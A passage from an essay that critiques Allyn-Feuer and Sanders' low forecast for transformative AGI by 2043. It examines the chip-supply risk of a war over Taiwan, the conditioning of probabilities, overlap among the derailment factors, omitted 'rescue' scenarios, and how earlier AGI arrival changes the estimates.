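- **Lost staff:** TSMC's engineers might flee or refuse to work, and replacements would not know the company's processes well enough to make chips economically.
- **Missing inputs:** The fabs need foreign gases, chemicals, spare parts and technical support. Toolmakers might also be able to disable their machines remotely.
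- **Sanctions and redirected output:** China might keep the chips for itself, or other countries might refuse to buy them.
- **Lost investment:** Companies might stop building fabs in Taiwan, even if the existing ones kept running or a war merely seemed likely.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chair, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. He had a motive to say so, since it might discourage an attack, but the dependence is real. The Washington Times (2026) reported that US intelligence also expects a US-China conflict over Taiwan to cause major disruption to American access to chip technology.

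In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that TSMC made all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. A commenter objected that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel perhaps two, and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung for its leading graphics chips. Samsung did make Nvidia's gaming chips, but TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip of the same generation.

Sanders replied that AGI was feasible without TSMC, but that losing it would probably delay AGI by a handful of years. Nvidia would have to bid for space in Samsung's fabs, and Samsung would have to get out of contracts with other customers. Engineers would then have to adapt the designs to Samsung's process, make new masks (the stencils that print circuits onto silicon) and reduce the number of faulty chips. TSMC's other customers would want the same space, so the industry would also have to build new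 fabs.

Sanders thought that in 2023 Apple would have outbid Nvidia for whatever capacity was left. That is no longer so clear, because by October 2025 Nvidia was worth over $5 trillion, more than any other company. His other scenario now seems more relevant. He imagined that by 2035 Nvidia might already be using most of the advanced capacity at both TSMC and Samsung, and so would have nowhere to move its production.

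Some production has since left Taiwan. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, and TSMC has said Arizona will eventually hold about 30% of its most advanced capacity. Samsung agreed in July 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla in Texas, and Huawei gets AI chips from fabs in mainland China. But the Arizona wafers still needed advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and TSMC did that in Taiwan. Amkor, an American packaging company, did not plan to start production at its Arizona plant until 2028. A war over Taiwan would still stop most production of advanced AI chips, though no longer all of it.

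Two recent wars disrupted the industry without noticeably slowing frontier AI, which suggests that it can cope with smaller shocks. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shut down two companies that made about half the world's chip-grade neon, and chipmakers got by with stockpiles, recycling and other suppliers. During the war with Iran in March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The war also halted production of helium, which fabs use to cool wafers, in Qatar, the source of about a third of the world's supply.

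Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that a war involving the United States or Taiwan would likely delay transformative AGI by years. That claim is too broad because it covers the Iran war, which involved the United States. It remains plausible for a war involving Taiwan, because chipmakers can replace a gas supplier far more easily than they can replace the world's leading chip manufacturer.

### How often a severe war would mean missing 2043

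The 75% seems high even on the authors' own assumptions. In the discussion of TSMC, Sanders wrote that if AGI is likely to come in the last five or ten years before the deadline, a delay of a few years "might have a 50/50 shot" of pushing it past 2043. The delay required depends on how closely AGI arrival dates cluster near the deadline. The table compares two cases. In the first, every world on track for AGI reaches it in the last five years, with arrival dates spread evenly over that period. In the second, 60% do, and the other 40% are spread evenly over the earlier years.

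| Delay from the war | Chance of missing the deadline if all arrive in the last five years | Chance if 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | 24% |
| 3 years | 60% | 36% |
| 5 years | 100% | 60% |
| 10 years | 100% | 74% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say only that arrival in the last five years is more likely than not, which fits the right-hand column better. In that column, a 75% chance of missing the deadline requires a delay of more than ten years. Even these figures favor the forecast, because they assume the war comes before AGI and that a year of lost chip production delays AGI by a full year, although researchers could keep improving their software on the chips they already had.

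One commenter thought a war might set AGI back by five years, but not twenty. If there is as little time to spare as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect, a five-year delay would usually be enough to push AGI past 2043. Another commenter expected AGI much sooner, so he thought only something like a full nuclear exchange could delay it long enough. Both disagree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly about how much damage a war would do, but mostly about how much time there would be to recover.

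The 75% is also difficult to reconcile with the estimate for nuclear war. If great-power nuclear wars have a 10% chance of happening and a 70% chance of derailing AGI, they account for 7 of the 30 percentage points of derailment risk. The other severe wars have a 30% chance of happening and must account for the remaining 23 points, so they would have to derail AGI about 77% of the time, more often than nuclear wars would. It is hard to see why nuclear wars would be less disruptive on average than conventional ones, even though some might be very limited.

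Replacing the 75% chance that a severe war would derail progress with Sanders' 50% lowers the overall chance of derailment by war to 20% and raises the war factor to 80%. The forecast rises only from 0.40% to 0.46%. If the chance of severe war were also 30% instead of 40%, the factor would be 85% and the forecast 0.49%. Keeping the 75% but raising the chance of severe war to 45% would give a factor of 66% and a forecast of 0.38%.

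## Whether the derailment factors overlap with the technical stages and with one another

Christiano doubted that war should have its own factor. He wrote that he did not understand what the 70% was a probability of, and called war "just a consideration that lengthens timelines". He read the 70% as the chance of AGI after a forecaster has considered war, divided by the chance before. A war over Taiwan would make chips scarcer, which would raise the cost of running AGI and slow the growth of chip production. A forecaster who had already accounted for these effects in the technical stages should not lower the forecast for them again.

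Christiano also objected to multiplying probabilities at all. He argued that delays add up, and that a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. He compared the forecast to a sum of five quantities that each follow a bell curve. The sum has a 50% chance of being above its average, but a forecaster who requires all five to be above their own averages gets 1/2^5, or about 3%. Sanders answered that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities. Christiano replied that this doesn't help, and he is right, because the forecaster is still requiring all five quantities to be above average when only their sum needs to be.

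The objection has less force against the derailment factors than against the technical stages, because a war that delays progress by three years doesn't count as a derailment if better algorithms save four. But the forecaster then has to allow for such gains when estimating what share of wars would prevent transformative AGI by 2043, and an estimate of 75% can include only a small allowance for them.

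### What the technical stages leave out

Christiano guessed that the technical stages might give the probability of AGI "given that nothing weird happens in the world". Sanders confirmed this. He thought it easier to forecast disruptions separately than to blend them invisibly into fewer factors. Written as a formula, the two-step version of the cascade that Sanders gave another commenter is:

P(transformative AGI by 2043) = P(on track without derailments) × P(no derailment, given on track)

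The formula works only if the technical estimates leave out derailments. Suppose that 10 worlds in 1,000 would reach transformative AGI undisturbed, and that derailments would stop six of them. The correct probability is then four in 1,000. If a forecaster's technical estimates already allow for derailments, they come to four in 1,000, and multiplying by the 40% chance of avoiding derailment counts the derailments twice and gives 1.6 in 1,000.

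Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not fully separate the technical estimates from the derailment estimates. They cite stringent AI regulation and the cooperation of regulators when explaining their 46% for chips and power. Slow permits for power plants are an ordinary part of building and belong in a technical estimate, but stringent AI regulation is what the later 70% is meant to cover. They don't say how many points they subtracted for it in the 46%. If they subtracted five, restoring them would raise the forecast from 0.40% to 0.44%. Even if the technical estimates already allowed for every derailment in full, the correct forecast would be only 1.06%.

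In their first footnote, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that they could have conditioned the events in a different order. Any order gives the same answer if the estimates are adjusted to match. A chip estimate that comes before regulation may include the risk of regulation. But the regulation factor must then assume that chip production boomed despite that risk, so it should be higher than 70%.

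### Three criticisms of the conditioning

One commenter made a similar argument about regulation. Heavy regulation would slow both algorithms and hardware, so a world where both advanced quickly probably didn't have much of it. Suppose heavy regulation has a 30% chance of happening and makes technical success a third as likely. Then only 12.5% of the worlds with technical success had heavy regulation.

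He also thought Allyn-Feuer and Sanders confused chronological order with logical order. If most worlds that complete the technical stages do so just before the deadline, almost no time is left for derailment afterwards, so a 62% chance of it makes no sense. They could reply that they meant worlds that would have completed the stages without interference. But he didn't think this fitted the paper either, because they often assume that AGI already exists when they estimate the risk of derailment, for instance from engineered pandemics.

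Sanders replied that the derailments come before transformative AGI. He expected ordinary AGI to arrive well before it, and thought it reasonable to consider what early AGI might do in between. The commenter objected that one can't simply multiply probabilities conditional on one kind of AGI by probabilities of another kind. Sanders then settled on the two-part formula, and added that early AGI probably exists before the end in most worlds that stay on track.

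This is a good answer on the logic. It also deals with the point about regulation, because a world that is only on track hasn't succeeded yet, so its success can't be evidence that regulation stayed light. But it doesn't justify all the numbers, because early AGI can add to the danger only in the years when it exists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered doubling a 2% to 6% risk from engineered pandemics to allow for AI and better biotechnology. If the risk doubled only in the last five of the 20 years, it would rise to 2.5–7.5%, not 4–12%.

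The commenter also criticized the 30% chance of derailment by war, which seemed reasonable to him if chipmaking stayed concentrated in Taiwan, but not in a world on track to expand chip production massively. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and conceded that the estimate might be too closely tied to the current distribution of production.

The concession seems right. A world that can expand chip production that fast can build fabs quickly, so it could also replace lost ones sooner. It would probably also have more fabs outside Taiwan, though TSMC could do much of the expanding in Taiwan. Halving the chance of derailment by war to 15% would raise the forecast to 0.49%.

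### Overlap among the derailments

Another commenter suspected double counting among the derailments themselves and wanted to combine all delays into one factor. He pointed to the chain from the First World War through the Great Depression to the Second World War. Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent of one another. That is hard to defend, because troop movements helped spread the 1918 influenza, the Depression helped bring Hitler to power, and COVID-19 caused a short but severe recession.

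Sanders also said that he and Allyn-Feuer had tried to estimate each derailment on the assumption that the others did not occur. Taken literally, this would make the forecast too high. Suppose there is a 10% chance of war and depression, and they always occur together. Assuming that either one does not occur then rules out the other, so the chance of avoiding each is estimated at 100%. The two estimates multiply to 100%, although the true chance of avoiding both is 90%. In a cascade, each estimate should assume only that the earlier steps have gone well.

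The estimates are also unlikely to follow either rule. The war forecasts that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected from other people did not exclude wars that follow a slump or a pandemic.

The possible error has limits. If no two derailments occurred in the same world, their probabilities would add up to an 85% chance of derailment. If they overlapped completely, every world that escaped the most likely derailment would escape them all. For overlapping factors, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise keeping the lowest probability of escape and setting the others to 100%, which gives a 70% chance of escaping every derailment.

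| How the derailments overlap | Chance of avoiding all five | Forecast for 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever affect the same world | 15% | 0.16% |
| As in the paper | 38% | 0.40% |
| Pandemics and depressions derail only worlds that war also derails | 44% | 0.47% |
| Complete overlap | 70% | 0.74% |

Complete overlap is implausible, because regulation and war would have to derail AGI in exactly the same scenarios, and international rivalry can make war more likely but regulation less likely. The 0.47% row is more realistic and differs little from the original forecast.

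Combining the derailment risks into a single estimate would not remove the difficulty either. Sanders pointed out that he would still have to look at how often wars and pandemics happen to make that estimate. But a single estimate is a useful check on the five factors, which together imply that 62% of worlds on track for transformative AGI would miss the deadline because of a derailment. A forecaster who finds that too high when asked directly should raise some of the probabilities of avoiding derailment.

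### Events that speed AI up

The paper has five factors for events that delay AGI and none for events that hasten it. Christiano thought that a forecaster who lists reasons for longer timelines should also list reasons for shorter ones. Another commenter suggested that a great-power conflict over Taiwan might lead governments to spend heavily on AI. When Sanders asked him how likely an invasion was to raise the chance of transformative AGI by 2043, he said perhaps 20%. He thought the likelihood would be higher for a war before about 2030 and close to zero for one in 2041, which would be too late for new spending to produce results.

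The commenter who made the three criticisms turned this asymmetry into a model. He added a third probability, the chance that a world not on track gets pushed onto it:

P(transformative AGI by 2043) = P(on track) × P(no derailment, given on track) + P(not on track) × P(a rescue, given not on track)

He suggested three possible rescues: an international race like the space race, an expensive superintelligence that supplies key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. Using rounded inputs, he calculated:

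0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14 = 14.2%

That is about 35 times the paper's forecast. With a 1% chance for each rescue, the forecast is still about 3.3%. Rescues matter so much because they can apply to the nearly 99% of worlds that are off track to begin with, while derailments can remove at most the 1.06% that are on track. Christiano made the related point that disruptions usually slow technology down but also tend to raise very small probabilities, because they add uncertainty.

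The commenter noticed the weakness in this argument himself. If the technical estimates are right, worlds on track for transformative AGI by 2043 only just make the deadline, while many of the others miss it by decades. A war could easily delay the first kind by two years, but a boom would have to speed up the second kind by twenty. Rescues should therefore be much rarer than derailments, and 5% for each rescue looks far too high on the paper's own assumptions.

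However, these scenarios would have to be very rare to leave the forecast roughly unchanged. If one in 250 off-track worlds still reached transformative AGI by 2043, the forecast would double, and if more than about one in 165 did, it would exceed 1%. Sanders conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer had given these scenarios no explicit probability, and that including them was "very reasonable" and would produce much higher numbers.

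Adding the rescues in full could also count some of their benefits twice, this time in AGI's favor. Sanders wrote that the technical estimates already assume that early AGI would rapidly accelerate progress and investment, which covers part of the boom and part of the scientific breakthroughs. But if the technical stages include good surprises while the bad ones get separate factors, the 1.06% is no longer an estimate for a world where nothing unusual happens. The clearest omission is a race between governments, especially since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count such rivalry as a cause of war.

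### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several commenters thought the whole forecast was an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a very low probability. Since almost anything can be split into stages, this method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen. It goes wrong when the forecaster doesn't account for how much success at one stage should raise the odds of the next, or overlooks other routes to the same result.

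One commenter thought it premature to call this a fallacy, because Yudkowsky had based it on two examples: Nate Silver's forecast about Trump, which was wrong, and the commenter's own estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work, which nobody can check yet. He added that businesses routinely estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying their estimates for each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

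Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss both errors and deny making either. They say their stages are general enough to cover many routes to AGI, since the stages don't depend on a particular algorithm or design. They also say they conditioned properly, and Sanders noted that without that conditioning his estimate for chip production would have been far below 46%.

This defence works better for the technical stages than for the derailments. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted most of the derailment risks for a world approaching AGI, but left the risk of depression at its historical rate. They also omitted the rescues, which are the kind of alternative route that Yudkowsky warned against overlooking.

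The forecast also depends on how many derailments it includes. One commenter suggested that a forecaster could keep adding dangers, such as the collapse of American democracy or AIs hacking the power grid. Five more factors of 95% would cut the forecast from 0.40% to 0.31%. That would be correct if each danger had a separate 5% chance of derailing AGI. But a forecaster can easily assign 5% to any danger that sounds serious, and many such estimates can add up to a higher risk than anyone would have given the group as a whole.

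### If AGI arrives earlier

The late-arrival assumption matters more than most of these overlaps because it affects all the derailment factors at once. It is at least consistent with Sanders' other views. In the online discussion, he guessed that the chance of transformative AGI would rise from 0.4% by 2043 to about 3% by 2053, and he pictured an S-shaped curve, with 20 years falling before the steep part. If the probability grows at a steady percentage rate between those dates, the rate is about 22% a year. Extending that rate backwards puts about 63% of the probability of arrival by 2043 in the last five years before that date.

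Someone who expects AGI much sooner needs different factors. If AGI would otherwise arrive around 2033, the 20 years of exposure would be halved. At a constant yearly risk, a 40% chance of severe war over 20 years becomes 1 − 0.6^(1/2), or 22.5%, over ten. If three in four such wars still derailed AGI, the chance of derailment would be 17% and the war factor 83%. The table applies the same assumption to the other factors.

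| Factor | 20 years of exposure | 10 years of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 84% |
| AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 83% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions | 95% | 97% |
| All five | 38% | 61% |

A reader who puts the technical stages at 50% would then forecast about 31% overall, compared with 19% using the paper's factors. Even that is probably too low, because the table leaves out the extra time to recover. A war just before 2033 would have to delay AGI by about ten years to push it past the 2043 deadline. If only one severe war in four caused that long a delay, the war factor would be 94%.

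The risk from regulation may not shrink in the same way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect opposition to grow as AGI gets close, so if AGI came earlier, the opposition would too. If regulation and AI-caused delay stay at 70% and 90%, the joint factor is 48% and the same reader's forecast is 24%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey suggests an earlier arrival of AGI than Sanders' curve does. In the experts' median forecasts, only about 22% of the probability of AGI before 2043 falls in the last three years of that period, compared with about 45% in Sanders' curve. But the survey's definition of AGI is easier to meet, so its forecasts may be a better guide to early AGI than to transformative AGI.

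The gap between those two kinds depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. Christiano thought automating research would radically shorten the time to AGI. Sanders expected a smaller effect, because even if AI made researchers four times as productive, the researchers would still need time and computing power for experiments. By 2026 AI was writing much of the code at leading AI companies, so this automation has begun. That alone doesn't show how quickly robots, fabs and power plants will follow.

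If the remaining technical stages follow early AGI quickly, there will be little time for a derailment, but if they don't, rapid progress in software could make some derailments more likely. If early AGI arrived in 2030 and transformative AGI would not arrive until 2042, the added danger from engineered pandemics would last about 12 years instead of five. Doubling the risk for that long would raise the 2% to 6% range to between 3.2% and 9.6%.
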